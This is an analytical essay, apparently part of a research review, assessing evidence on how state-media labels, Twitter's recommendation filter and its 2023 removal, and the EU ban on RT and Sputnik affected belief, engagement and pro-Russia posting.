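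Betzer and colleagues also cite an unpublished 2023 study by Tao and Horiuchi, who found that tags naming authoritarian countries had no effect on perceived accuracy, while tags naming democracies made posts seem more accurate. This fits the Canadian result on Facebook. It also makes it hard to infer from experiments on Americans how a "Russia state-affiliated media" tag worked during the war in Ukraine in countries where many people think well of Russia.

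### Belief and willingness to share

The July video in Nassetta and Gross's study claimed that elite American media were inventing stories about Russian election interference. People who watched it without a label trusted outlets such as CNN and NBC about 5% less than people who watched the birdwatching video. With YouTube's real label, the loss of trust was smaller and not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08). When the label text appeared inside the video, trust was indistinguishable from the birdwatching group's.

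The pattern fits the idea that a label protects viewers if they notice it, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Each comparison is with the birdwatching group, so going from p < 0.05 to p = 0.08 does not establish that the labelled and unlabelled groups differed. People who got the real label also had to watch on YouTube's own site, where they could see recommended videos, while the others watched inside the survey.

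*Source alerts can reduce the harms of foreign disinformation* (Arnold, Reckendorf and Wintersieck, 2021) found that alerts could make people less likely both to believe and to share political messages. One alert read "Determined by Twitter to be a Russian government account" and came with a red symbol below the post, which made it more prominent than Twitter's real tag. It also revealed more, because the posts came from pseudonymous accounts, and learning that an apparently ordinary user is a foreign government is more surprising than learning that a news outlet has a state owner.

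Betzer and colleagues tested Twitter's actual design and found no reduction in belief in false tweets. The table shows the change in the perceived accuracy of these tweets compared with the group that saw no tags. Participants rated accuracy from 1 ("not at all accurate") to 4 ("very accurate").

| Tag | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| China state-affiliated media | +0.037 | −0.035 to 0.109 |
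| Serbia state-affiliated media | +0.047 | −0.025 to 0.119 |
| State-affiliated media | +0.011 | −0.060 to 0.082 |
| All three together | +0.031 | −0.028 to 0.091 |
| Fact-check | −0.193 | −0.264 to −0.122 (calculated) |

The tags also had no measurable effect on trust in the Global Times or on belief in its true tweets.

The combined interval makes it unlikely that the tags lowered perceived accuracy by more than 0.028 points on average, about a seventh of the fact-checks' effect. The effect on people who noticed the tags could have been much larger. If a fifth of participants saw the tag and it affected nobody else, their ratings could have fallen by up to 0.14 points (0.028 / 0.2) without taking the average outside the interval. The experiment therefore shows that Twitter's design failed in this setting, but not that information about state control has no effect on people who take it in.

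Participants also gave the false tweets low ratings even without a tag, averaging 1.92. This left limited room for ratings to fall further, though fact-checks still lowered them. Betzer and colleagues did not measure willingness to like or share the tweets, which could change even if belief does not, for instance because people are embarrassed to share a post that visibly comes from a foreign government.

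Any loss of credibility may also be short-lived. *Effects of state-sponsored political posts on perceived credibility and persuasion* (Shen, Shoenberger and colleagues, 2025) compared political posts by state-controlled media with posts by a non-governmental organisation. People rated the state media posts as less credible and less persuasive straight after reading them, but the difference shrank after a delay. Perhaps they forgot the source of a claim sooner than the claim itself.

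### Comments on YouTube

Experiments like these pay people to look at posts they did not choose. Bradshaw and colleagues instead studied comments by real viewers when YouTube introduced its label for American audiences on 2 February 2018. They took the most discussed videos of five state-funded channels from the three days before and three days after, 88 in all, and classified 8,071 comments as supportive, critical or neutral.

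| Channel | Comments | Critical before | Critical after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT (Russia) | 4,853 | 19.6% | 16.1% |
| Al Jazeera English (Qatar) | 1,584 | 34.6% | 25.4% |
| Voice of America (US) | 962 | 34.2% | 34.7% |
| TRT World (Turkey) | 438 | 27.9% | 44.8% |
| CGTN (China) | 230 | 25.7% | 28.0% |

The share of comments that criticised RT itself, rather than the content of a video, fell from about 9% to 3%, while for TRT World it rose from about 7% to 18% (both calculated from the regression results). RT's likes also fell, from 18.4 to 7.1 per 1,000 views.

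Bradshaw and colleagues suggest that RT had two audiences. Casual viewers, who found a video through a recommendation, may have seen the label and decided not to press "like". Committed fans, who are more likely to comment, may have dismissed the label or rallied to support the channel. TRT World was newer and fewer people knew of its ties to the Turkish government, so viewers were more likely to learn something from its label.

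This explanation is plausible and fits the importance of prior views in the experiments, but the evidence is too weak to establish it. There were only about nine videos per channel before the label and nine after, and one video on a divisive subject can attract hundreds of similar comments. The changes for RT and TRT World remained after accounting for how political the videos were, but equally political videos can still provoke very different discussions. Bradshaw and colleagues also collected comments for up to a month after each upload, so people may have written some of the comments on the earlier videos after the label was in place. YouTube showed the label only in the United States, and the researchers could not tell which commenters were there.

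Some of the reported effects are also larger than the data support. Bradshaw and colleagues say critical comments became 30% less likely for RT, but the rate fell from 19.6% to 16.1%, a drop of 18%. They report the drop in RT's likes as significant at p = 0.006, but their t-statistic of 1.99 would normally give a p-value of about 0.05. Likes per view fell on all five channels, including Voice of America.

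### Sharing on Facebook and Twitter

The largest effects come from comparing user activity before and after a platform introduced labels. In the Facebook field data that Moravec and colleagues analysed alongside their experiments, shares fell by 34% and likes by 46% after labelling. Facebook introduced the labels in June 2020, almost two years before it demoted Russian state media worldwide, so that demotion can't explain the drop. Other changes in the same months could still explain it.

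The China Media Project compared engagement with 33 Chinese state media accounts, each with more than 50,000 followers, in the 50 days before and after Twitter introduced its tags on 6 August 2020, excluding tweets with unusually high engagement. The three largest accounts, CGTN, Xinhua and the People's Daily, each lost more than 20% of their engagement per tweet, and the Global Times received 31% fewer likes. In *The Effects of Flagging Propaganda Sources on News Sharing*, Liang, Zhu and Li (2023) analysed 49,126 tweets from 30 Chinese media accounts and found that sharing fell immediately after the tags appeared and stayed lower over the long term, particularly for political content.

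Liang and colleagues interpret this as a corrective effect of the tag. But on the day Twitter announced the tags, it also said it would stop recommending the tagged accounts. Every account in both studies received the two measures together, so comparing dates cannot separate their effects.

To see why, write the engagement with a tweet as

E = I × q

where I is the number of times the tweet appears on a screen and q is the engagement per appearance. A demotion lowers I, whereas a label that works as intended lowers q. The public can count likes and retweets, which make up E, but in 2020 only Twitter and the account's owner could see I. If E falls by 20%, users may have seen the tweets just as often and responded 20% less. Or they may have seen them 20% less often and responded exactly as before.

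Users may even have engaged more with these accounts' posts each time they appeared. Twitter estimated from its own experiment that its filter cut reach by 30%. If the filter cut these accounts' reach by the same amount, a 20% fall in engagement would mean that engagement per appearance rose by 14% (0.80 / 0.70 = 1.14), as may also have happened with the Russian government accounts in 2022. The filter alone could then explain the whole drop in engagement.

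Sharing fell most for political content, a hint that users were also reacting to the tag. The filter applied to all of an account's tweets regardless of subject, so it does not obviously explain this difference. The most striking exception in the China Media Project's sample was iPanda, a state broadcaster's account about pandas, whose likes and retweets both rose by more than 50% even though it carried the tag. Twitter allowed the account to advertise but said the account had not done so since the tags were introduced.

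People may well care more about state control when they read tweets about Taiwan than tweets about pandas. But the filter may also have hurt political tweets more because they depended more on search and recommendations. The news also changed between the two periods, and the China Media Project warns that its comparison does not prove causality.

Hu Xijin, then editor-in-chief of the Global Times, complained on 14 August 2020 that his account was growing more slowly and that people were unfollowing him. Losing recommendations could explain the slower growth but not why existing followers would leave. The tag is a more likely cause of the unfollowing, though the evidence is one editor's impression of his own account.

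The same problem affects the 25 Russian journalists whose retweets fell below a forecast after 28 February 2022. The forecast came from an ARIMA model, a standard method for predicting a series from its own past. In the version used here, the predicted change from one day to the next depends on the changes over the previous two days and on the previous day's forecast error:

yₜ = φ₁yₜ₋₁ + φ₂yₜ₋₂ + θ₁εₜ₋₁ + εₜ

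Here yₜ is the change in retweets on day t, εₜ is that day's forecast error, and φ₁, φ₂ and θ₁ are coefficients fitted to the data. No term represents the tag, the filter or the war, so the gap between the forecast and the actual count can include the effects of all three.

A second analysis makes it unlikely that retweets stopped growing because interest shifted from one subject to another. The journalists' English-language tweets fell into five topics, including NATO, the fighting in Ukraine and the bans on Russian media. Growth in retweets stopped in all five after 28 February, and no topic gained enough to make up for the losses in others. Twitter may have tagged some of the journalists a few days before its announcement, but complaints about the tags and about Western measures peaked on 28 February, which suggests that Twitter added many of them that day.

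In late March 2022, Twitter again introduced several measures at once. China Media Project's *Tagged on Twitter* (2022) reports that tweets linking to Chinese state media began to carry a box with an orange warning sign. Anyone who tried to like or share one saw a pop-up suggesting that they find out more first, and Twitter also reduced the tweets' visibility. A fall in sharing after that date could come from the box, the pop-up or the lower visibility.

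Twitter could have separated the effects of the tag and the filter by randomly assigning users to see the accounts with the tag only, the filter only, both or neither. Comparing the tag-only group with the group that had neither would have isolated the effect of the tag. Outside researchers could not run this test, and Twitter published no results from one.

### Why the field effects are larger

On Twitter, the filter may fully explain why engagement fell in the field even though the label had no effect in Betzer and colleagues' experiment. Facebook introduced its labels without the 2022 demotion and engagement still fell by a third or more, so the drop there needs another explanation.

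Repetition may explain some of it. Betzer and colleagues showed participants six tagged tweets, and perhaps 16% of those in the group with no country named noticed the tag, which is about what a 3% chance of noticing per tweet would produce. At that rate, 78% of people would notice the tag after fifty tweets, which a regular reader of an outlet could see within weeks. But regular readers are also the most likely to know already who runs the outlet, or not to mind. Repetition also builds up gradually, so it fits poorly with the immediate drop that Liang and colleagues found on Twitter, which looks more like a filter being switched on.

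The ranking system can also enlarge a small change in behaviour. An experiment measures how one person responds to a post that researchers show them, but on a real platform, that person's decision not to share also affects who sees the post next. In the simple model described earlier, a post goes first to 1,000 people and each viewer brings in 0.8 more, for a total audience of 5,000. If a label makes every viewer 10% less likely to share, and the number of further viewers falls in proportion, from 0.8 to 0.72, the audience becomes 1,000 / (1 − 0.72), or about 3,570. With 29% fewer viewers who each share 10% less, total shares fall by 36%.

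The label's effect on total shares is amplified more when more of the audience arrives through sharing. If each viewer brought in only 0.2 others, the same 10% drop in willingness to share would reduce total shares by about 12%. The drop on Facebook could therefore come from a modest reaction to the label on posts that spread widely, or from a strong reaction on posts that mostly reached the pages' own followers. Facebook's count of views per post would help distinguish these cases, because the audience shrinks much more in the first than in the second.

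## Twitter's removal of its filters and labels in 2023

Twitter introduced its labels and its filter together in August 2020, so outsiders could not tell their effects apart. It removed the filter at the end of March 2023 and the labels about three weeks later, on the night of 20 April. If the filter had been reducing state media's audiences, those audiences should have grown from late March, while the labels were still in place. Any effect of removing the labels should have appeared only after 20 April.

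### The order of events

- About 28 March: Several Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media accounts start to gain followers. Around the same time Wenhao Ma, a Voice of America reporter, notices that Twitter is recommending Chinese state outlets he does not follow.
- 4 April: Twitter labels NPR, the American public radio network, "US state-affiliated media".
- 5 April: Semafor's *Twitter is no longer policing Russian and Chinese state-backed media* (2023) reports that Izvestia, Xinhua and the People's Daily are among the top search results for their names. The "Stay informed" warnings on links to state media sites have also gone.
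- 6 April: Between 21:10 and 23:39 GMT, Twitter deletes the sentence in its policy that promised not to recommend or amplify state-affiliated media.
- 7 April: Vladimir Putin's presidential account and the Russian foreign ministry are back in search results and recommendations too, according to Titcomb (2023), in *Putin's Twitter account resurfaces as Russia comes in from the cold*.
- 8 April: Twitter changes NPR's label to "Government-funded Media" and gives the BBC and Voice of America the same one, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk changes NPR's Twitter label to 'Government-funded Media'*. PBS also receives it.
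- 12 April: NPR stops posting on Twitter. Twitter changes the BBC's label to "publicly funded".
- 20 April: Late in the evening, Twitter drops every label, from RT and Xinhua as well as NPR. The policy page disappears too, according to Michigan Public's *Twitter removes all labels about government ties from NPR and other outlets* (2023).

For about nine days, Twitter recommended accounts that its published policy said it would not recommend. Semafor suggested that a technical fault might be the cause, since Musk had laid off many of the engineers. Two former employees told NPR that the company had removed the filters deliberately. One of them, a former executive, said that the safety team "took a chainsaw" to the rules at Musk's direction. The executive had heard this second-hand from current and former staff, but the deletion of the policy sentence also makes a fault unlikely.

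### Followers of RT, CGTN and Press TV

The filter mainly hid accounts from people who did not already follow them, so the effect of removing it should be visible in follower counts. Suppose an account gains 300 followers a day and loses 500, so that it shrinks by 200 a day. If recommendations bring in another 300 a day, it grows by 100 a day instead.

*State-controlled media experience sudden Twitter gains after unannounced platform policy change*, by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes changes of this kind. DFRLab examined 42 labelled accounts belonging to RT, China's CGTN and Iran's Press TV. It took follower counts from the monitoring tool Meltwater, which recorded them each time an account tweeted, and averaged them by day. The data cover 146,666 original tweets from 1 January to 19 April 2023. Twitter removed the labels the following day, so their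 removal cannot explain the change.

Many of the accounts had been losing followers for months. The upturn began on 28 March for RT's main English account, RT Arabic and CGTN Arabic, on 29 March for CGTN America and Press TV, on 1 April for CGTN Africa, and on 5 April for RT's Spanish account. Press TV's small French account had already been growing slightly, and its growth sped up on 29 March.

RT, CGTN and Press TV belong to different governments and publish in several languages for different regions, but they had Twitter and its filter in common. A big story about the war might bring readers to RT, and a marketing campaign might bring them to CGTN, but neither would explain why Press TV's French account began growing faster on the same day that CGTN America began to grow.

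This suggests that Twitter changed something, but not necessarily the filter. Twitter could have altered its recommendations for all news accounts that week, and DFRLab did not compare the three networks with outlets that had never been filtered. The evidence that removing the filter was responsible comes from NPR's sources and from tests by Ma and Semafor, which found state outlets in places where the old rule had barred them from appearing.

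Eight of the 16 accounts that DFRLab discusses by name kept losing followers, including RT's UK news and documentary accounts and CGTN's French, Spanish and Russian ones. DFRLab suggested that Twitter might promote only accounts within certain ranges of follower numbers, but the accounts that gained followers included both large and small ones. A simpler explanation may be that ending a filter only makes an account eligible for recommendation again, and the ranking system must still predict that strangers will react to its posts before recommending them.

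The gains were also tiny compared with the size of the accounts. *Twitter changes stoke Russian, Chinese disinformation* (Klepper, 2023) reports that RT Arabic had just under 5.23 million followers on 1 January and just over 5.24 million in late April. That is a rise of about 0.2%. The timing of the upturn is useful evidence about its cause, but follower counts are weak evidence of how many more people saw RT's posts.

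### Views and engagement after the filter

Reset, a London non-profit that tracks state propaganda, counted views, which are a much closer measure of reach. Klepper reports that Reset found Russian state media were getting 33% more views than a few weeks earlier. He adds that this meant more than 125,000 extra views per post, which would put the earlier average at about 380,000. That seems far too high, because posts by 12 leading English-language state media accounts averaged only 47 likes and reposts in early 2023. The 33% increase may still be right even if "per post" is wrong.

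Reset later compared Twitter with other platforms in a study that the European Commission published as *Digital Services Act* (2023). Between January and May 2023, average engagement with pro-Kremlin accounts rose by 36% on Twitter and fell by 20% on Facebook. It stayed about the same on the other platforms Reset monitored.

This allows a rough difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in an affected group over the same period. Growing interest in the war should have raised engagement on every platform. Twitter's rise was 36 percentage points larger than the change on platforms where engagement was flat, and 56 points larger than the change on Facebook. Facebook is the worse comparison because Meta had its own measures against Russian state media, and their effects may still have been growing.

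The sizes of the increases after Twitter removed its filters can also be compared with the declines after it switched them on. Reversing a 30% decline takes a 43% increase, because 1 / 0.70 = 1.43.

| Measure | Filter on | Rise needed to undo it | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | −30% (Twitter's experiment) | +43% | +33% (Russian state media, Reset) |
| Retweets or engagement | −28% (four Russian government accounts, Reset) | +39% | +36% (pro-Kremlin accounts, Reset) |

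The two figures in each row match more closely than one would expect, given that they come from different sets of accounts and that Reset's pro-Kremlin group includes influencers whom the filter never covered. Twitter was also changing other things that spring, including the advantages it sold to subscribers. Still, reach and engagement rose by roughly the amount expected from the earlier measurements, which is good evidence that the filter had worked.

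### The 70% rise after the labels went

The best-known figure about the reversal covers a later period, the 90 days before and the 90 days after the labels disappeared. In *X's Unchecked Propaganda*, Sadeghi, Brewster and Wang (2023) of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, compared likes and reposts across the two periods for 12 English-language accounts, four each from Russia, China and Iran. The Hill's *Russia, China, Iran state media see boost on X* gives further counts for individual outlets.

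| Account | 21 January – 20 April | 21 April – 20 July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT | 1.3 million | 2.5 million | about +90% |
| Press TV | 215,000 | 425,000 | +97% |
| TASS | 302,000 (calculated) | 493,000 | +63% |
| Global Times | 249,000 (calculated) | 314,000 | +26% |
| The other eight (calculated) | about 860,000 | about 1.25 million | about +45% |
| All 12 | 2.93 million | 4.98 million | +70% |

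The accounts posted almost the same number of times in both periods (62,551 and 63,108), so the average per post rose from 47 to 79. RT accounted for nearly 60% of the increase.

Sadeghi and colleagues presented the rise mainly as a result of removing the labels, although they also mentioned the end of the filter. Their dates make it impossible to credit the labels alone. If the filter ended on 28 March, the "before" period contains 66 days with both measures and 24 days with only the label. Let a be the average daily engagement with both measures, b with the label only, and c with neither:

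66a + 24b = 2.93 million

90c = 4.98 million

The second equation gives c as about 55,300 a day. The first has two unknowns, so these totals fit very different accounts of what happened:

- If ending the filter changed nothing, a and b are both about 32,600. The whole 70% rise then came after the labels went.
- If nothing changed after 20 April, b equals c, and a is about 24,300. Ending the filter then raised engagement by 128%, and the 70% figure is too low, because the "before" period already includes 24 days of the higher level.
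- If ending the filter raised engagement by 33%, as Reset found for views, a is about 29,900 and b about 39,800. That leaves a rise of 39% after 20 April.

Even in the last case, the 39% does not isolate the effect of the labels, because Twitter began removing the old blue check marks from accounts that did not pay on the same day it dropped the labels, as Ortutay (2023) reported in *Musk's Twitter drops labels calling global media groups like NPR 'government-funded'*. Fewer than 5% of the accounts with old check marks appeared to have paid. Nine of the 12 accounts NewsGuard studied had subscriptions by September, and Twitter ranked subscribers' posts higher. State outlets that paid could therefore have gained an advantage over newspapers that did not. Sadeghi and colleagues do not say when the nine subscribed.

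The news also changed. The later period included the Wagner mercenary group's mutiny in Russia in June 2023, and Press TV's third most popular post mocked President Macron over the protests in France. NewsGuard had no comparison group of ordinary news accounts, so it could not tell how much of the rise was due to such events. A large effect from the labels is also hard to reconcile with Betzer and colleagues' experiment, in which most people overlooked the labels.

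Even the people who benefited confused the removal of the labels with the removal of the filters. On 21 April, RT's editor-in-chief, Margarita Simonyan, thanked Musk because users could now find her in search, and the CGTN reporter Li Jingjing blamed the label for having hidden her posts, according to Semafor. State outlets had already been back in Twitter's search results for at least two weeks.

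### From editorial control to funding

Nieman Lab reported that Twitter defined an outlet as state-affiliated if a government controlled its editorial content through money, political pressure or control of production and distribution. Twitter's policy had exempted outlets such as NPR and the BBC, but the company deleted that exemption after labelling NPR state-affiliated.

NPR had a yearly budget of about $300 million, and less than 1% of it came from the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which the federal government funds. Musk told an NPR reporter that he was choosing accounts to label from a Wikipedia page on publicly funded broadcasters, according to WHYY's *NPR quits Twitter after being falsely labeled as 'state-affiliated media'* (2023). When the reporter sent him NPR's finances, he replied, "Well, then we should fix it."

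Twitter's fix was a new category, "government-funded", for outlets that got "some or all" of their money from a government and might have "varying degrees" of government involvement in their editorial content. That definition could cover NPR with its 1% government funding, the BBC with its licence fee, and a broadcaster that takes orders from a ministry, so users could no longer tell from the label which kind of outlet they were looking at. RT and Xinhua kept the older "state-affiliated" label, which NPR had also carried for the first few days.

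Musk defended the funding test by arguing that it was naive to think a government has no influence over an outlet it pays for. Twitter's old definition gave him some support because it listed money as one possible means of editorial control, but the label was meant to mark the control rather than the funding. John Lansing, NPR's chief executive, replied that all journalism gets its revenue from somewhere and that independence is what matters. NPR's board, for instance, is appointed without government influence.

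Musk's decision-making was as unstable as the categories. Before Twitter launched the filter in 2020, its staff consulted researchers and human rights groups. In April 2023 the BBC reporter James Clayton emailed Musk to query the BBC's label, and Musk replied, "Is the Twitter label accurate?", as Clayton recalls in *Elon Musk*. In the interview that followed, Musk promised to change the label to "publicly funded", and Twitter did so several hours later, according to the BBC. When Twitter removed the labels altogether, Musk told NPR that Walter Isaacson, who was writing his biography, had suggested it.

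The 2020 rules also depended on the company's discretion. They came with a published definition and a right of appeal, but neither gave outsiders a way to make Twitter keep the filter or to find out promptly that it had been removed. A new owner could therefore undo almost three years of his predecessors' work in a few weeks.

### Musk's case for letting users decide

In April 2023, former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev argued in a tweet that Ukraine would disappear because nobody needed it. When a user asked Musk why he allowed such posts, Musk replied that people should decide for themselves. The year before, he had tweeted that all news sources are partly propaganda, "some more than others".

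The argument has some force against the filter. Someone has to decide which outlets count as state media, and platforms have done this badly, as when Twitter gave Caixin the same tag as the People's Daily. Users also cannot see a filter working, so they cannot object to a choice they don't know the company has made.

Under Twitter's filter, people could already choose to see RT by following it. Removing the filter therefore affected those who had not made that choice. The ranking system now determined whether they saw RT, based on the reactions it predicted.

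The argument is even weaker as a case against labels. If some outlets are more propagandistic than others, readers need to know who controls them in order to judge them, and a label provides that without hiding anything. Musk could have dropped the filter and kept an accurate label. By September 2023 the company had not explained why it removed both. Semafor noted that Tesla, another of Musk's companies, has large business interests in China, but also that the decision may not have come from Musk. Nobody has shown that Tesla's interests played a part.

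## The European Union's ban on RT and Sputnik

Unlike Twitter's filter, the EU's ban on RT and Sputnik did not depend on who owned the platform, and it applied even to people who had chosen to follow the outlets.

### What the law required

*Council Regulation (EU) 2022/350* (2022) prohibits operators from broadcasting content from six listed outlets, or helping others to do so, "by any means", such as cable, satellite, internet providers, video-sharing platforms and apps. It also suspended the outlets' broadcasting licences. The annex lists Sputnik and RT's English, UK, German, French and Spanish services, but not RT Arabic.

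A separate article prohibits knowingly and intentionally taking part in evading the ban, for instance by acting as a substitute for a listed outlet. The outlets' staff may still do research and interviews in the EU. The Council wrote that the measures should last until Russia ends its aggression and its media stop their propaganda against the EU. The EU's General Court upheld the ban in July 2022.

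The regulation does not name search engines or social networks. In a letter published as *EU RT and Sputnik takedown order to search engines and social media*, the European Commission argued that a search engine helps the public reach RT's website by listing it. Search results for users in the EU therefore could not contain links to the two outlets or short descriptions of their content.

The letter also applied the ban to individuals' posts that reproduced RT or Sputnik material, and it told social networks to delete them, according to Engadget's *EU tells Google to delist Russian state media websites from search*. A screenshot of an RT article would fall under the ban. Read literally, the letter requires platforms to check every user's posts, which is far harder than blocking a list of accounts.

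### How platforms applied it

Meta announced on 28 February, before the ban became law, that it would restrict RT and Sputnik in the EU, as Malay Mail (2022) reported. Twitter said on 1 March that it would comply once the ban took effect and would keep its labels and filter in place outside the EU, according to ABS-CBN's *Twitter to comply with EU sanctions on Russian state media*.

Twitter geoblocked the outlets in the EU. Users there could not open the outlets' tweets or see other people's retweets of them, but they could still type the outlets' handles in their own tweets. Twitter located users using signals such as IP addresses, wireless networks and phone masts, so changing the country in a profile did not get around the block.

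Two months later, Glazunova, Ryzhova and colleagues (2023), in *A platform policy implementation audit of actions against Russia’s state-controlled media*, checked how well the blocks worked. Between 6 and 12 May 2022, they tried to access 13 RT and Sputnik accounts on six platforms from ten countries. They were in Germany, Spain and Australia and used a VPN to simulate the other seven. The table shows their results for the five EU countries they tested.

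| Platform | Blocked | Still accessible |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Germany, Hungary, Lithuania, Poland | Spain |
| Facebook | Germany, Hungary, Poland, Spain | Lithuania |
| Instagram | All five | – |
| Telegram | Germany, Hungary, Lithuania, Poland | Spain |
| TikTok (desktop) | Videos hidden in Germany, Hungary, Lithuania, Poland | Spain, for some accounts |
| YouTube | All five, as part of its worldwide ban | – |

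TikTok's mobile version still showed the videos that its desktop version hid. Even where Twitter applied its block, it left the accounts of RT's video agency Ruptly and Sputnik's Russian-language radio service open with only a label. The British government asked Twitter in March to restrict the outlets, but in May Twitter was still only labelling them in the UK.

The audit found no explanation for the gap in Spain, but it shows that EU users had not necessarily lost access. A study that compares EU users with others therefore measures the effect of the ban as platforms applied it, including its failures.

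### Comparing users inside and outside the EU

The most detailed study of the ban's effects is *Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent, June 2026 version, which replaces earlier drafts). It examines whether people in the EU wrote fewer pro-Russia tweets after losing access to RT and Sputnik.

The researchers used Twitter's research interface to collect tweets containing "NATO", its French abbreviation "OTAN", or words beginning with "russ" or "ukrain". They used profiles to identify users living in five countries under the ban (Austria, France, Germany, Ireland and Italy) and two outside it (the United Kingdom and Switzerland). They excluded countries bordering Russia or Ukraine, where the war could have affected people differently. The final sample has 677,780 tweets by 146,633 users between 22 February and 15 March 2022.

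A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, classified each tweet as pro-Russia, anti-Russia or neutral and listed up to five topics. The prompt defined pro-Russia content as messaging that "supports, justifies, or aligns with Russian interests" in the war. This definition is broad enough that a tweet blaming NATO for the war could meet it without praising Russia. The model classified 22% of the tweets as pro-Russia. As a check, Caesmann and colleagues also measured how closely the language of each tweet resembled that of Russian and Ukrainian government accounts, and the main results were in the same direction.

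Comparing the EU with the other two countries has a weakness, because other things besides the ban changed in the EU in early March. For example, refugees were arriving, and the EU gave them temporary protection on 4 March. Events like these could have made people less willing to defend Russia.

Caesmann and colleagues therefore also compared users who were "connected" to the banned outlets with users who were not. Users counted as connected if, before the ban, they had retweeted, replied to or mentioned RT or Sputnik, or had interacted with someone who had. Only 6.2% of users were connected, but they wrote 19% of the tweets. Connected users did not necessarily work for the outlets, agree with them or read them.

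The resulting design is a triple-difference. It compares the change among connected users in the EU with the change among unconnected users there, and then compares that gap with the same gap outside the EU. Suppose that connected EU users write 70% as many pro-Russia tweets after the ban as before, unconnected EU users write 90% as many, and nothing changes outside the EU. A change in mood that affected everyone in the EU equally could explain a fall to 90%. Relative to that level, connected users' tweets are at 0.70 / 0.90 = 0.78, so the estimated effect is a 22% fall.

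The model they fitted is

E[Yᵢₜ] = exp(β₁CᵢEUᵢBₜ + β₂CᵢBₜ + β₃EUᵢBₜ + γXᵢBₜ + αᵢ + δₜ)

Here Yᵢₜ is the number of pro-Russia tweets by user i on day t. Cᵢ is 1 for connected users, EUᵢ is 1 for users in the EU, and Bₜ is 1 from 2 March onwards; otherwise each is 0. The term αᵢ allows for some people always tweeting more than others, and δₜ allows for busy and quiet days. Xᵢ stands for two characteristics that might change how a person reacted to the war: how pro-Russia their tweets were before the ban, and how much their area traded with Russia. The coefficient of interest is β₁, which applies only to connected EU users after the ban. Its estimate is −0.245, and taking the exponential gives 0.783, which is a 21.7% fall in pro-Russia tweets.

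### Fewer pro-Russia tweets

| Tweets counted | Whose tweets | Change | 95% confidence interval (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russia | Connected EU users (triple-difference) | −21.7% | −32% to −10% |
| Pro-Russia | All EU users | −13.6% | −19% to −8% |
| All about the war | All EU users | −6.7% | −13% to 0% |
| Pro-Russia, citing RT or Sputnik | EU users who cited them | −68% | −84% to −35% |
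| Pro-Russia, not citing them | All EU users | −13.1% | −18% to −7% |
| Pro-Russia | Frequent pro-Russia posters in the EU | −14.5% | −26% to −1% |

All rows except the first come from a simpler difference-in-differences between EU and non-EU users.

Before the ban, a connected EU user posted about one pro-Russia tweet every two days. A 21.7% fall works out to 0.11 fewer tweets per person a day, or about one and a half fewer over the two weeks after the ban.

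The headline estimate of 21.7% is also less secure than its prominence suggests. It is meant to show how much more pro-Russia output fell among connected users than among unconnected ones. When Caesmann and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, output fell by 20.7% among connected EU users and by 9.5% among unconnected ones, each compared with similar users outside the EU. Those figures imply an extra fall of only about 12% (0.793 / 0.905 = 0.876). Without the adjustments for prior attitudes and trade, the triple-difference estimate is 13.8%. The joint model assumes that prior attitudes affected both groups' later tweeting in the same way, which probably accounts for much of the gap.

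The estimate also depends heavily on French users. Without them, the extra fall shrinks to about 10% and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Dropping any of the other four EU countries leaves the estimate close to the original.

The direction of the result is more robust than its size. The estimate stayed negative in all 17 alternative versions of the model, including one that allowed for a separate shock in each country on each day. Caesmann and colleagues also shuffled the "connected" tag at random among the users in each country 100 times, and no shuffle produced as strong a result as the real data. Users who had interacted directly with the outlets and users one step away reacted about equally. The estimate weakened when the researchers extended the definition of "connected" to people three or four steps away.

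For EU users as a whole, the 13.6% fall is measured only among people who posted at least one pro-Russia tweet during the three weeks, because everyone else's count was always zero. The full sample had 51,887 such people (1,141,514 daily observations divided by 22 days). They also posted 6.7% fewer tweets about the war, and most of the missing tweets were pro-Russia. They posted an average of 0.577 war tweets a day, of which 0.207 were pro-Russia, so the two percentages imply a daily loss of 0.039 war tweets, including 0.028 pro-Russia tweets. Their other war tweets fell by only about 3%.

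### Almost nobody cited the outlets

Preventing people from linking to RT explains very little of this decline. Only 356 users in the sample posted a pro-Russia tweet that linked to or mentioned RT or Sputnik. Their citations of the outlets fell by about 68% in the EU, as expected when the accounts and links stop working, but there were too few of them to affect the total. Tweets that never named the outlets fell by 13.1% and account for nearly all of the overall decline.

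This is the most surprising result in the study. It may mean that RT and Sputnik influenced many people who never cited them, or that something else that coincided with the ban made EU users less willing to post pro-Russia tweets.

Several checks count against the second reading. The number of anti-Russia tweets did not change, although a general turn against Russia might have raised it. Coverage of Russia and Ukraine in 16 newspapers became more negative both inside and outside the EU when the invasion began, with no separate shift in the EU on 2 March. Users within two steps of the outlets reduced their pro-Russia output by 22%, while those three or more steps away reduced theirs by about 7%, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

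These checks support the triple-difference estimate more than the 13.6% estimate. The triple-difference compares people within a country, so it can control for daily shocks in each country. Controlling for those shocks in the simpler comparison behind the 13.6% would also remove the ban's effect, because the ban varies only by country and day. About 94% of the comparison group lived in the United Kingdom, so the 13.6% comes mostly from comparing five EU countries with Britain. Any event that affected British users differently in those two weeks would distort it.

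The comparison group's behaviour may also have changed after the ban. Mentions of RT and Sputnik fell by more than half in the EU but rose by about a third outside the EU. If the outlets focused more on countries where people could still see them, British users may have received more of their material and therefore posted more pro-Russia tweets. The gap between the two groups would then overstate how much EU users cut back on such tweets.

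The timing of the decline raises another doubt. The daily estimates turn negative from 2 March, when the law took effect, but Aguerri and colleagues' description suggests that Twitter began to withhold the accounts a day or two later. If so, a drop on the first day would need another explanation, such as the blocks on other platforms or a reaction to news of the ban. Some users may have censored themselves for fear of being next, and Caesmann and colleagues accept that self-censorship could explain part of the decline.

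### Frequent posters did not fill the gap

The ban on RT and Sputnik gave other pro-Russia accounts a chance to take over the outlets' audience. Caesmann and colleagues studied 1,357 users, inside and outside the EU, who had written pro-Russia tweets or replies on at least four of the eight days before the ban. Those in the EU reduced their pro-Russia output by 14.5%. They posted pro-Russia tweets on as many days as before, but fewer per day.

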